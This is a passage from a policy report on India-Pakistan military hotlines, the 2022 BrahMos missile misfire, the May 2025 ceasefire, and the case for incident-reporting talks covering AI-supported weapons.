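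India denied the missile threat, according to the headline of The Pioneer's *India rejects report of missile threat to Pak during tension*. Pakistani sources in The News International's *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter-strike, Abhinandan capture* say both countries prepared for missile strikes, and credit urgent diplomacy, Pakistani restraint and the pilot's release with preventing a war. Pakistan returned the pilot within 72 hours.

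If the Reuters account is right, the secure line worked and Doval used it to deliver a threat. Pakistan evidently took the threat seriously. Whether the call helped is much harder to tell, because it may have hastened the pilot's release or hardened Pakistan's preparations, and the United States and China were pressing both governments at the same time. Akhtar argues that poor communication contributed to a greater use of force in 2019. It may have, but both governments had also decided to use force publicly, and a better telephone line would not have changed that.

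### The missile accident of 2022: seven minutes of flight

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It injured nobody but damaged civilian property. The Federation of American Scientists reconstructed the event from official statements and open sources, and most of the times below come from Pakistan's military.

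| Date and Pakistani time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar detects a fast object 104 km inside India, near Sirsa |
| 18:46:45 | The object, which has turned north-west, crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It hits the ground, 124 km inside Pakistan |
| Following six hours | Pakistan reportedly grounds all military and civilian aircraft and puts frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert |
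| 10 March | Pakistan's military describes the event at a press conference |
| 11 March | India's defence ministry acknowledges an accidental firing |
| 14 March, 13:00 | Pakistan reportedly ends the alert at its bases |
| 15 March | India's defence minister makes a statement to Parliament, and Pakistan's foreign minister rejects it |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers |

Pakistan's military said that its air defence had performed perfectly, but its claim to have tracked the missile continuously from launch is doubtful. *The missile incident and Indian misinformation*, published by the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, repeats that claim. Indian officials placed the launch near Ambala air base, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first saw the missile, near Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers the Indian location more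 likely, because a BrahMos base is known near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At nearly three times the speed of sound, the missile would have needed about three minutes to cover that distance, so Pakistan's radars may have missed roughly the first third of its flight.

The two sides also disagreed about where the missile was going. Pakistani officers believed it had been heading for an Indian firing range in Rajasthan before it suddenly turned. Indian defence sources said it followed the path it would have taken in a war, although "certain factors" kept the target out of danger. Pakistan's version suggests a test that went wrong, but the Indian version is more alarming because it means a Pakistani officer who thought the missile was on an attack route would have been right.

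Pakistani officials said they did not try to shoot down the Indian missile because their peacetime procedures differ from those for war. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News, in *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. Neither government has confirmed this. Pakistani officers said they had taken "whatever tactical actions had to be taken", which could mean preparing a retaliatory strike or just the alert.

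A hotline call could hardly have helped while the missile was in the air. Pakistan detected it three minutes before it crossed the border. In that time an Indian air force officer would have had to recognise the accident and tell army headquarters, whose staff would then have had to ring Rawalpindi. The analyst Christopher Clary told Bloomberg News that Pakistan would have had only minutes or even seconds to coordinate a response. But a call could have helped a great deal during the alert at Pakistani bases, which reportedly lasted almost five days. Pakistan did not know whether a second missile might follow. According to the same Bloomberg report, Indian air force officials were shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches, and a call could have told Pakistani commanders this.

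### The silence afterwards

By most accounts, India did not call Pakistan. Pakistani officials said publicly that India had not used the military hotlines, and unnamed Indian sources told Bloomberg the same. Sethi finds no public evidence that either government used the foreign secretaries' line. She points out that Pakistan could have used a hotline to ask for information, or India could have used one to provide it.

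One source, the Indian newspaper The Tribune, reports otherwise. Its September 2026 article *India-Pakistan military incidents that nearly escalated in last 3 decades* says the two militaries activated their hotlines after the accident, but it cites no source and gives no time. The militaries might have talked later in the week. However, according to the Stimson Center, Pakistan complained that India had been silent for more than 24 hours. No named official has contradicted Pakistan's account.

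Pakistan spoke first, at a press conference on 10 March. Major General Babar Iftikhar, the military's spokesman, said that the missile was certainly unarmed, that Pakistan was not attributing any intention to India and that India should explain. The next day, India's defence ministry expressed deep regret and blamed a technical malfunction, according to The Wire's *India expresses deep regret over accidental firing of missile at Pakistan* (2022). DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* reports that a senior Pakistani security official, whom Reuters did not name, called the admission "very nonchalant".

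On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that the missile had been released during an inspection, that a formal inquiry would determine the exact cause and that India was reviewing its procedures. Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022) reports that he also assured members that the system was very reliable. The Wire noted that he did not identify the type of missile, the launch site or the armed service responsible. Pakistan already knew or suspected most of this, so India gained little secrecy by withholding it and probably lost some credibility.

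The Pioneer's *Pakistan rejects India's response to accidental missile launch, demands joint probe* reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, called the Indian minister's statement "incomplete and insufficient". Pakistan had already asked for a joint investigation, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan demands joint probe into 'accidental' India missile fire* (2022). It later repeated the request, and India did not respond, according to The News International's *BrahMos missile*. India had an obvious reason to resist, since a joint inquiry would have shown Pakistani officers how Indian crews prepare, secure and launch one of the country's main missiles. But India offered no lesser form of access, such as a technical briefing or written answers to Pakistani questions.

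### The inquiry and the dismissals

India's explanation changed over the following months. The first statement blamed a technical malfunction, but Indian officials soon spoke of human error and possible lapses by a group captain and others. In August the air force announced that a court of inquiry (a military fact-finding board) had blamed the launch on three officers who had deviated from standard operating procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* quotes the finding. According to The Tribune, an air vice marshal led the inquiry, which examined the role of at least four officials.

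The Federation of American Scientists points to a commercial reason for India to prefer human error as the explanation. In January 2022 India had agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and a technical fault in the missile might have put off other buyers. This motive does not show that the finding was false, and an explanation can change honestly as investigators learn more, but it gave Pakistan grounds to discount an inquiry that India conducted alone.

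More detail emerged only because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued. In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile had fired because its combat connectors were still attached to a junction box. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that the inquiry had heard 16 witnesses. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Hassan, 2024), a sceptical Pakistani commentary, reports that the air force also said the convoy commander had not made sure the crews disconnected all the loaded missiles before the convoy moved.

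An attached connector may explain how a launch command could reach the missile, but not why anyone or anything sent one. Indian defence sources had said in 2022 that a launch would require someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. NDTV reports that the firing happened during a simulation exercise. A simulated command might have reached a live missile, but press accounts of the air force's reply to the court do not report this. After an accident with an AI-supported weapon, Pakistan would also want to know why the command was sent, and the answer might be in software records that neither side would like to share.

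Sharma, an engineering officer, maintains that he followed procedure completely. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that in a later filing he called the air force's reply misleading and accused it of concealing material facts. Both he and the air force have an obvious interest in the outcome. A government lawyer opposing his petition in 2023 was much franker about the misfire than the government had been with Pakistan in March 2022. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation* reports that the lawyer told the court India had "stood embarrassed before the international community" and that the misfire could have led to war.

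Dawn's *Indian missile incident* (2022) quotes Pakistan's Foreign Office calling the Indian findings "unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate". Some Pakistani analysts doubt that the launch was an accident. Atia Ali Kazmi, in a study for CISS, rules out an accident and argues that the launch was either inadvertent, by which she means careless, or deliberate. Carelessness is close to what India found. There is little evidence that the launch was deliberate, and anyone who believes it was has to explain why India would attack a neighbour with one unarmed missile that hit nothing of military value. But two years of partial and changing explanations helped that theory persist.

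### May 2025 and after

In May 2025, a conversation over the DGMO hotline stopped the fighting. India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, and Pakistan's, Major General Kashif Abdullah, talked on 10 May, and the decision by both sides to cease military action was announced that evening. Rahul Singh (2025) writes in *Steps Planned to Boost Confidence at Indo-Pak Border* that President Donald Trump announced the decision, and that India has consistently maintained that the two countries reached it bilaterally. Pakistan's military credits US mediation (see the earlier chronology).

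US officials were active during the crisis. Kimball and Liang cite an unnamed source who said that Vice President J.D. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed a plan to Trump on 9 May for the US to act as an intermediary. Vance then told Modi that Washington feared a "dramatic escalation". The same article cites a New York Times report that American concern rose sharply after the strike on Nur Khan air base, which is near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Two months later, a Pakistani official, Rana Sanaullah, claimed that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, but it suggests why outsiders acted quickly.

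The Indian and Pakistani accounts conflict less than they seem to. American pressure may have persuaded the two governments to stop fighting, but their officers still had to agree on which operations would stop and when. If so, India can truthfully cite the DGMO call, and Pakistan can cite the diplomacy that came before it. The public record does not show whether the call would have taken place on 10 May without American involvement.

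The DGMOs continued to use the hotline afterwards. Business Today reported on 12 May that they would speak again that day, and that in tense periods such as that month they used the hotline several times daily. On 15 May the Indian army announced that, after the DGMOs' understanding, the two sides would "continue the confidence building measures" to reduce the alertness level, but it did not specify the measures. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told his parliament that the ceasefire had been extended to 18 May and suggested that the DGMOs had spoken again on 15 May. The Indian army would not confirm the call. The two governments were evidently cooperating, but they did not give the public a shared account of when their officers had talked.

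The ceasefire calls did not settle everything that had happened during the fighting. Rumours spread on social media that India had struck Kirana Hills, a site near the Pakistani city of Sargodha that analysts link to nuclear storage. On 12 May 2025 Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who ran India's air operations, denied the strike. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuke facility* reports that in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said a Harop loitering munition had searched for Pakistani radars, failed to find one, run low on fuel and come down on the hills.

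Business Today's headline, *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'*, is more definite than Chauhan's own words. The article quotes him as saying that the munition "must have come and hit one of those hills", which sounds as if he inferred the impact rather than knew of it from tracking. He insisted that India had not targeted the site. If he is right, a weapon may have hit a nuclear site by accident during a war, and neither newspaper mentions a message to Pakistan about it. India may not have known at the time that it had anything to report. Malik, the army chief during the Kargil war, responded that such an accident could cause immediate retaliation.

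The next reported military incident was a collision between a Pakistani corvette, PNS Hunain, and an Indian warship in the north Arabian Sea on 15 September 2026. India accused the Pakistani ship of closing in at high speed, and Pakistan accused the Indian ship of aggressive manoeuvres close to its vessel, according to Hindustan Times' *Arabian Sea face-off*. Each foreign ministry summoned the other side's chargé d'affaires to protest. Neither country has had an ambassador in the other's capital since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *India protests to Pakistan over collision of naval ships at sea*. Early reports mention no call between the navies, which have no hotline of their own.

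### Why the lines go unused

Missing rules only partly explain why India did not quickly warn Pakistan about its stray cruise missile. No agreement clearly obliged India to give a warning within minutes, but nothing prevented it from calling, and in other cases officers called without any such duty. After an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in October 2011, for example, the DGMOs talked, and according to The Tribune the helicopter flew home that evening after some diplomatic persuasion behind the scenes.

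The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies contends that India's silence in 2022 violated the 1991 airspace agreement. This is debatable, since the agreement does not require an immediate warning. But it does require reporting without delay, and if that duty did not produce a call within two days, another general duty might not either. The 2026 collision happened despite a clear rule that warships must stay three nautical miles apart, and the two governments then cited their agreements mainly to accuse each other.

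At least for the first hour, a lack of procedure explains India's silence better than a lack of legal duty does. The air force owned the missile, but the army ran the hotline. Officers were busy preventing further launches and may not have known at once where the first missile had landed. These reasons cannot explain two days of silence, because Pakistan had described the flight on television by the evening of 10 March, and any official in New Delhi could have called a Pakistani counterpart.

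Fear of blame fits those two days better. In 2011 India had a reason to call because it wanted its helicopter and crew back. In 2022 it had nothing to recover, and calling would have meant admitting a lot, including a failure of control over a missile it had just begun to export. The sparse public statements, the missing details in Parliament and the lawyer's later talk of embarrassment all support this explanation. It remains an inference, since no Indian official has publicly explained why India didn't call or confirmed that anyone decided not to. The same motive could apply to Kirana Hills, but only if India knew about the impact during the fighting.

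Sethi puts more weight on political choice, arguing that the two states have sometimes chosen not to use hotlines that worked technically and had clear procedures. The 2019 crisis supports her. Modi faced a general election within weeks and was under pressure to respond to the bombing, and a friendly-looking call from Khan could have lost him support. Yet Doval reportedly called Munir at the same time, so the Indian government seems to have been avoiding talks between leaders that the public might hear about, not all contact. Sethi's argument is less convincing for the 2022 accident, which happened in a calm period when both governments were still observing the 2021 ceasefire and had an interest in playing the event down.

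Akhtar adds that both countries have come to rely on third parties, above all the United States, to manage their crises. The May 2025 crisis partly supports this. A government that expects Washington to intervene may wait for the American call, which lets it stop fighting without appearing to ask its rival for anything. But third parties did not replace the DGMOs, who still had to agree on the ceasefire. Reliance on third parties also explains almost nothing about the first two days in 2022, when no outside government is known to have carried messages. Even if one had, its diplomats would have known less than the Indian air force about why the missile had launched.

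Channels go unused for different reasons depending on the type of event. In a deliberate confrontation, leaders avoid calls that could make them look weak, and outsiders can help by giving them an excuse to talk. After an accident, the side at fault has the information its rival needs and the strongest reason to withhold it. An AI-related incident would usually be an accident. A new hotline or legal duty would not be enough if the officer who has to make the call expects it to be treated as a confession.

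## Deciding whether to hold talks

There is a reasonable case for narrow talks between officers about accidents, and a much weaker case for a broad dialogue on military AI. Even the narrow case depends on the untested claim that officers would use a new incident channel after an embarrassing mistake. Anyone proposing talks would also have to address India's official position, which rules out dialogue with Pakistan while terrorism continues.

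### The official positions in late 2026

In August 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that normal relations could move forward only in an environment free of terrorism, hostility and violence (Manhotra, *India-Pakistan Ties Can Move Ahead Only After End to Cross-Border Terror*, 2026). In September his ministry went further, saying Pakistan had to act against terrorism before the world could believe its assurances (The New Indian Express, *Pakistan must take 'credible action' on cross-border terrorism*, 2026). This matters for an incident channel, which would carry assurances such as a message that a launch was accidental.

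Musadik Malik, Pakistan's climate change minister, came to Delhi for a cultural forum that India hosted from 20 to 22 November for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional group that includes India, Pakistan, China and Russia. India's culture secretary, Vivek Aggarwal, said the two sides held no formal bilateral talks, though Indian participants talked to Malik over banquets and informally during the forum (Business Standard, *No formal bilateral talks between India, Pak on sidelines of SCO forum*, 2026). India did hold a bilateral meeting with Iran there, so the multilateral setting was not what prevented formal talks with Pakistan.

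Nalin Kohli, a leader of India's governing BJP, does not speak for the government, but he gave the same reason as Jaishankar more bluntly. "There can be no dialogue as long as terrorism is directed against us," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *'No special invite, ties unchanged'*.

A change of government in Delhi might not change this position. Shashi Tharoor, an MP from the opposition Congress party, also wants Pakistan to dismantle its "infrastructure of terror" before bilateral dialogue resumes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tharoor*. Some Indians disagree. Pakistan Telegraph's *Normalising ties with country* reports that over 100 prominent citizens of the two countries signed a letter in mid-2026 asking for renewed dialogue. Omar Abdullah, the chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, said nobody should object to talks meant to improve relations, according to Prokerala's *Pakistan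 must end terrorism before talks can resume* (2026).

Pakistan's government says that it wants to talk and that India is the obstacle. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in November that resuming dialogue depended on New Delhi's conduct, according to BolNews' *Dar* and The Express Tribune's *Dar puts onus of talks on India* (2026). In Delhi, Malik said Pakistan was open to "evidence-based discussions" but that dialogue did not mean compromising its stances, according to The Express Tribune's *India urged to choose talks over provocation* (2026). He suggested a bilateral or multilateral forum where each side would show the other its evidence on terrorism, according to Amar Ujala's *मंत्री मलिक की बोलती बंद* (2026).

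Pakistan would also accept outside help. In July its Foreign Office said it was ready to join if any country wished to engage both sides on peace and security (Radio Pakistan, *Pakistan has strong legal, political standing on all issues with India*, 2026). This offer probably makes talks less attractive to India, which maintains that even the halt in fighting in May 2025 was arranged bilaterally.

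These statements are about political dialogue in general, not military AI. In practice, India's refusal also does not cover all contact. Its DGMO continued to use the hotline after the fighting of May 2025, and in January 2026 the two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations as usual. India would therefore probably reject a proposal for "talks with Pakistan on AI", but it might consider adding AI to the DGMOs' calls, because it does not seem to count those calls as dialogue.

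### India's talks with China

Over the same months India negotiated with another rival, China, while publicly blaming it for trouble on the border. In July and August 2026 tensions rose between Indian and Chinese troops at Taksing in the state of Arunachal Pradesh, near the disputed Line of Actual Control that separates the two armies. Their corps commanders met at Wacha in India on 6 September and at Damai in China the next day. Rana (2026), in *India, China hold first eastern-sector Corps Commander talks over two days*, describes these as the first talks at that level in the eastern sector.

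A second round of talks between Indian and Chinese commanders began on 8 November and lasted nearly ten days. They discussed how troops should deal with each other on the ground, how to maintain communication channels and how to prevent misunderstandings, according to IBC World News' *India, China hold second round of talks to ease Arunachal LAC tensions*. India's foreign ministry said the talks were meant to improve border management and prevent "any escalation", Hindustan Times reports. In an October statement quoted in Prokerala's *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently* (2026), the ministry had said that trouble arose when Chinese forces departed from established patrolling patterns, and that both sides were using talks to "avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation". An incident channel with Pakistan would have almost the same purpose.

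An Indian official could reply that China and Pakistan are different cases. India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring the murder of civilians, while its quarrel with China is largely about where soldiers may patrol, which soldiers can discuss. India also maintains that its relationship with China will depend on the state of their border, so trouble there is a reason to talk, whereas India treats terrorism as a reason not to talk to Pakistan. China is also much stronger than Pakistan, which makes silence riskier for India. These differences are real but apply mainly to political dialogue. Soldiers can discuss a stray drone or a mistaken air-defence shot as easily as they can discuss patrols.

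The Chinese case is weaker evidence that such talks work. Sentinel Assam's *India-China Hold Second Round of Military Talks Along Arunachal Pradesh Frontier* cites a former head of India's border police who reportedly confirmed face-offs at several places in October, between the two rounds. Further west, in Ladakh, the armies have held 23 rounds of similar talks since 2020, yet the standoff there lasted more than four years. The reports of the 2026 rounds also do not mention AI. But the comparison does show that India can hold military talks during a dispute without treating them as a concession.

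### What Indian and Pakistani specialists think

The fullest evidence on how Indian and Pakistani specialists see these risks comes from BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear dangers. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) combines a survey with two meetings of participants from both countries. The British government funded the project, and the research ended before the fighting of May 2025.

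In July and August 2024 BASIC sent a questionnaire to 109 specialists, and 44 completed it: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside South Asia. They came from universities, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and BASIC or its network already knew many of them. They scored the effect of 11 technologies on preventing crises between India and Pakistan, and separately on managing them, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). They could skip any technology they did not know well. They also rated how mature each technology was in the two countries.

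The table gives the average scores for the four uses of AI and, for comparison, two other technologies. C4ISR is a military abbreviation for command, communications, computing, intelligence and surveillance.

| Technology | Preventing crises: Indians | Preventing crises: Pakistanis | Managing crises: Indians | Managing crises: Pakistanis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
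| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Quantum technology for C4ISR | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Repussard and colleagues report that Pakistani respondents viewed almost every technology much more negatively than Indian respondents did. They suggest that people rate a technology more favourably when their own country leads in it. The scores support this for hypersonic missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons, but not for AI. In five of the eight AI comparisons in the table, the Pakistani average is equal to or higher than the Indian one. With so few respondents, differences of a few tenths mean little, and the near-agreement on AI may be due to chance. If it is real, AI would be an easier subject for talks than missile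 defence.

The survey also justifies less alarm about decision-support systems than one might expect. Both groups rated AI for command and surveillance at about four, the midpoint of the scale, which means they expected it to do about as much good as harm. They worried far more about disinformation, where each group thought the other country was ahead. But scores generally fell as technologies matured, and both militaries have gone further with AI since 2024, so specialists might be more worried today.

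In November 2024 BASIC brought together experts and current and former officials from both countries in Manama, Bahrain. The five technologies they chose to discuss in depth included AI for information warfare and for cyber operations, but not AI for weapons or for command and surveillance, the two categories that cover most of the systems in this report. The meeting is therefore more useful as evidence of how the two sides interpret each other's statements than as a source on those systems. One participant said that their country's quantum computing was purely for defence against cyber-attack and so threatened nobody. A participant from the other side replied that it would also make that country much better at launching cyber-attacks.

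A second meeting, in Istanbul in February 2025, looked for remedies. Participants strongly agreed that it would be dangerous ever to remove people from nuclear command systems. Two Pakistani and two Indian participants, Rabia Akhtar, Adil Sultan, Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey, wrote up the proposals, none of which is government policy. The proposals include promises by each state to keep a person in the decision-making loop, an extension of the 1988 non-attack pledge to cyber-attacks on nuclear command systems, a ban on deploying fully autonomous weapons, and discussion of new technologies over the DGMO hotline or a separate line. The four acknowledge that current relations make these ideas difficult to carry out.

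### The case for talks

Some Pakistani analysts already argue for official talks. Two of them, in an article for CISS, the Islamabad think tank, want bilateral discussions of disruptive technologies, especially in command-and-control systems, along with better communication channels and agreements on responsible use. They also present India's AI programme as the main source of danger, so an Indian reader may suspect that they want talks in order to slow India down. A more neutral version of the argument has four premises:

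1. AI-supported systems can make mistakes, or act faster than leaders can check them.
2. The other side may read such a mistake as intent.
3. The existing lines do not cover such events, or officers do not use them.
4. Officers would use a narrow new channel, and the other side would believe what it heard.

**Mistakes and speed.** AI-supported systems will almost certainly be wrong sometimes. Even if India's targeting system is 94 per cent accurate, as an Indian officer said, about six in every hundred of its assessments are wrong, and a war would produce many assessments. Having less time to decide makes this worse. The Manama participants worried that AI would shorten the time for decisions in cyber operations, and Khalid Banuri, a retired Pakistani air commodore, made a similar point about crises generally in Dawn's *Diplomacy, new war technology vital to deter India, say experts* (2026).

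No public evidence links AI to a dangerous mistake between India and Pakistan, so nobody can say how often to expect one. AI might also prevent some mistakes, for example by filtering out false alarms. Still, AI could cause a dangerous mistake, and a channel would also be useful for accidents that don't involve AI, such as the stray Indian missile that flew into Pakistan in 2022.

Repussard and colleagues explain why an apology might not be enough. Each government thinks of itself as peaceful and assumes its rival knows this. Each also expects bad faith from the other, so it tends to dismiss a reassuring signal as a trick or a sign of weakness. An officer with those assumptions could easily mistake a stray loitering munition for the start of an attack.

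But the closest real case went better than this theory predicts. After the missile accident of 2022, which happened in a calm period, Pakistan's military did not fire back or publicly accuse India of launching the missile deliberately. On 10 May 2025, with both sides already firing missiles, a Pakistani officer would have had far less reason to assume an accident. So misreading seems unlikely in peacetime but quite plausible in a crisis, when an explanation would also be hardest to believe.

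There is good evidence that the existing lines have gaps, but missing arrangements and officials' reluctance to call are separate problems with different remedies. New rules could require an immediate warning, and the air forces could get a line of their own. Another line would not overcome the reluctance that apparently kept Indian officials from calling in 2022. For some events, using the existing line between the directors general of military operations would be easier than creating a new one, since they already discuss drones and stray aircraft.

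**Use and belief.** The weakest premise is that the two sides would use the channel and believe what they heard through it. This depends partly on officers being willing to report their own side's failure to an enemy, and the one close precedent counts against that. The regular DGMO calls, yearly lists of nuclear installations and notices of missile tests are more encouraging, but they are routine exchanges that embarrass neither side.

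It is somewhat easier to argue that India and Pakistan would believe messages sent through a channel than that they would use it. In May 2025 each DGMO trusted the other's word enough to stop fighting, and during the Kargil conflict Indian officers learned something useful even from statements they thought false. But Repussard and colleagues expect that in an intense crisis, leaders on both sides would worry about whether even an agreed ban on cyber-attacks would hold. They would have the same worry about a message saying that a missile was fired by mistake.

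The last two premises concern only a channel. Someone who rejects them could still support a meeting where each side explained what it means by a person "in the loop", since a shared vocabulary would be useful even if the two countries never used a new channel. That would be a modest reason for talks, and India's leaders might well think the benefit too small to justify the political trouble.

### The case against, and some replies

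**Talks would reward a state that India accuses of sponsoring terrorism.** Manish Tewari, a Congress MP, claims that every Indian effort to reach out to Pakistan has led to a terrorist attack. He overstates, but Indians have reason to be wary. The Kargil conflict began within months of the Lahore summit of 1999. But the two countries' directors general of military operations restored the ceasefire in 2021, and both armies were still observing it a year later.

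Whether a meeting becomes a reward probably depends more on its publicity than its content. When Malik came to Delhi for a forum on culture, a Congress spokesperson said the government should be "ashamed" of inviting him. A visit by a Pakistani general to discuss AI would draw much fiercer criticism. The objection is therefore a good one against a public summit or a meeting of foreign secretaries. It is much weaker against a conversation between the two DGMOs, who already talk, because it would give Pakistan no new recognition.

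**A safer crisis may embolden armed groups.** In *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?* (2016), Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers measures that would stop a militant attack from leading to a conventional war. He warns of a moral hazard, in which India could encourage more attacks by protecting Pakistan from their consequences. He thinks it would be negligent for India to give up the threat of conventional retaliation unless Pakistan had a record of disbanding the groups that attack India.

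An incident channel would help Pakistan distinguish an accident from a deliberate strike, and India could still order a strike. However, if the channel made both governments less afraid of accidental escalation, the sponsors of armed groups might take more risks. India might also become more willing to retaliate, which should discourage them. Pakistani participants in the BASIC meetings had the opposite fear, that India's technological lead would tempt it to push harder in a crisis. It is hard to know which effect would be larger, but both are probably small because a channel for accidents would remove only a small part of the danger of war.

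**Disclosure helps the opponent.** Some participants in Istanbul thought that military secrecy and ambiguity strengthen deterrence. Secrecy about military AI also hides weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. If the Indian army explained that its software had mistaken a decoy for a missile launcher, Pakistan would know which decoy to build.

The best reply to this objection is that the first message need not explain the failure. A Pakistani commander whose radar shows an incoming object mainly needs to know whether India ordered the launch, whether more objects are coming and where this one is heading. India can answer those questions without describing any software. The objection becomes more serious later, when Pakistan asks what caused the failure. It would also defeat most proposals for the two armies to list their AI systems.

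**Either side could lie over a channel.** Repussard and colleagues name deception as one of two main obstacles to using hotlines between India and Pakistan. The other is the fear that a call will look like weakness or be misread. The 2008 hoax call shows that deception can also come from outside both governments. With AI, a government could launch a deliberate strike and blame the software, and the victim would struggle to prove otherwise.

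A government that passed off an attack as a malfunction would lose the other side's trust, which the DGMOs need for everyday matters such as ceasefire violations. Its next true report would not be believed. That might not deter a leader who expected the lie to win a war, so a message about an accident should never oblige the recipient to lower its defences. Commanders could weigh the message alongside the radar picture, and those who ignored it would be no worse off than today.

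**India also arms against China.** India's forces face both Pakistan and China, so a bilateral limit on autonomous weapons would bind India on both fronts and Pakistan on only one. According to Repussard and colleagues, the steps that would reassure Pakistan could leave India more exposed to China. India also fears that China will supply Pakistan with advanced systems, although participants in Istanbul suggested that Pakistan's access may be more limited than people assume. Reports in 2026 that Chinese satellites may have helped Pakistan watch Indian troops during the May 2025 fighting can only have strengthened this fear. Asked about the reports in November, India's foreign ministry said it would follow such developments closely, according to Hindustan Times.

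This objection is nearly decisive against bilateral limits on weapons, and it largely rules out the Istanbul proposal to ban fully autonomous ones. It has little force against a duty to report accidents, which would not require India to remove any drones from its border with China. Indian officers would still worry that whatever they told Pakistan's military would reach China. The 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents restricts what information each side may pass to third countries, and negotiators could copy that clause even if the agreement has lapsed.

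**CBMs do not address the causes of the conflict.** This criticism is much older than the debate about AI. *Beyond Incrementalism* (Dalton 2013) describes a cycle in which a crisis produces an agreement, the two governments lose interest in carrying it out, and another crisis undoes any progress. Government experts held cordial meetings on CBMs in December 2011 and December 2012, but neither produced an agreement. Dalton later added that existing measures do not deal with growing nuclear arsenals, missile defence or the changing conventional balance. Governments easily reject any measure that seems to weaken their deterrent.

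All of this seems right, and an incident channel would not change it. But Dalton also identifies a smaller aim for confidence-building measures, "avoiding inadvertence", and puts the notice of missile tests in that category. An incident channel belongs there too. Its supporters should promise only fewer misunderstandings, because if they promise a step towards peace, people may judge the channel by the state of Kashmir.

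In 2013, Dalton proposed that leaders combine small steps with bold symbolic acts, as at Lahore in 1999. The Kargil conflict later that year showed how quickly such progress can be undone. Dalton also warned, more practically, that the two states have struggled to make even simple additions, such as including cruise missiles in the notice of missile tests. A proposal on AI would have to be simpler than the cruise missile one, or offer both sides more.

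**The fighting in May 2025 stopped without an AI channel.** This is evidence against the claim that the existing lines are useless. But ending a war that both governments want to end is a different task from explaining an accident that one of them wants to hide. One success is also weak evidence about the risk. If General Chauhan is right about Kirana Hills, the two countries got through an accident at a suspected nuclear site without any known message about it. Repussard and colleagues asked before the war whether restraint or luck had kept earlier crises under control, and the events of May 2025 did not settle the question.

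**The hotlines went unused for political reasons, so a new line would not solve the problem.** This is the strongest objection because it attacks the least supported premise in the case for a new line. In 2019 Imran Khan wanted to talk to Narendra Modi, but Modi apparently did not want to be seen talking to him. In 2022 India probably did not want to admit that it had lost control of a missile. Either motive could also prevent a new line from being used.

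A new line between leaders would not help when one of them wants to avoid the other, but an agreement could help when the motive is fear of blame, because it can make a call less of an admission. If both armies have promised in advance to send a short factual notice within minutes of losing control of a weapon, an officer who sends one is following a rule rather than volunteering a confession. The agreement could also state that a notice does not admit fault. The missile-test notices offer some support for this approach, but they describe planned events, and it is a guess that officers would behave the same way after a failure.

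The two armies could test that guess before negotiating anything. One DGMO could use a routine call to report a minor mistake by his own side, such as a surveillance drone straying across the Line of Control, without apologising or explaining the cause. If his counterpart recorded the report and later made a similar one, the two sides would have a basis for talks. If television news presented the report that evening as an admission of guilt, reports made through a separate channel for AI-related incidents would probably be treated the same way.

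## Choosing a forum and a first agenda

The weekly hotline call between the two DGMOs is probably the best place to start discussing accidents, and private meetings of specialists are the best place to draft texts for those calls. Track 1.5 talks, which mix serving officials with private individuals, seem a poor first choice at present. Newspapers described a June 2026 meeting in Colombo as Track 1.5, and India's foreign secretary publicly disowned it within days.

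### The Colombo meeting

In late June 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, held a regional security conference in the Sri Lankan capital. Delegates came from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the Maldives, Britain and elsewhere. Indians and Pakistanis also held a separate meeting at a hotel for a day and a half, according to Hindustan Times' *India, Pak conduct Track 2 diplomacy* (2026), which relied on unnamed people in New Delhi, Colombo and Islamabad.

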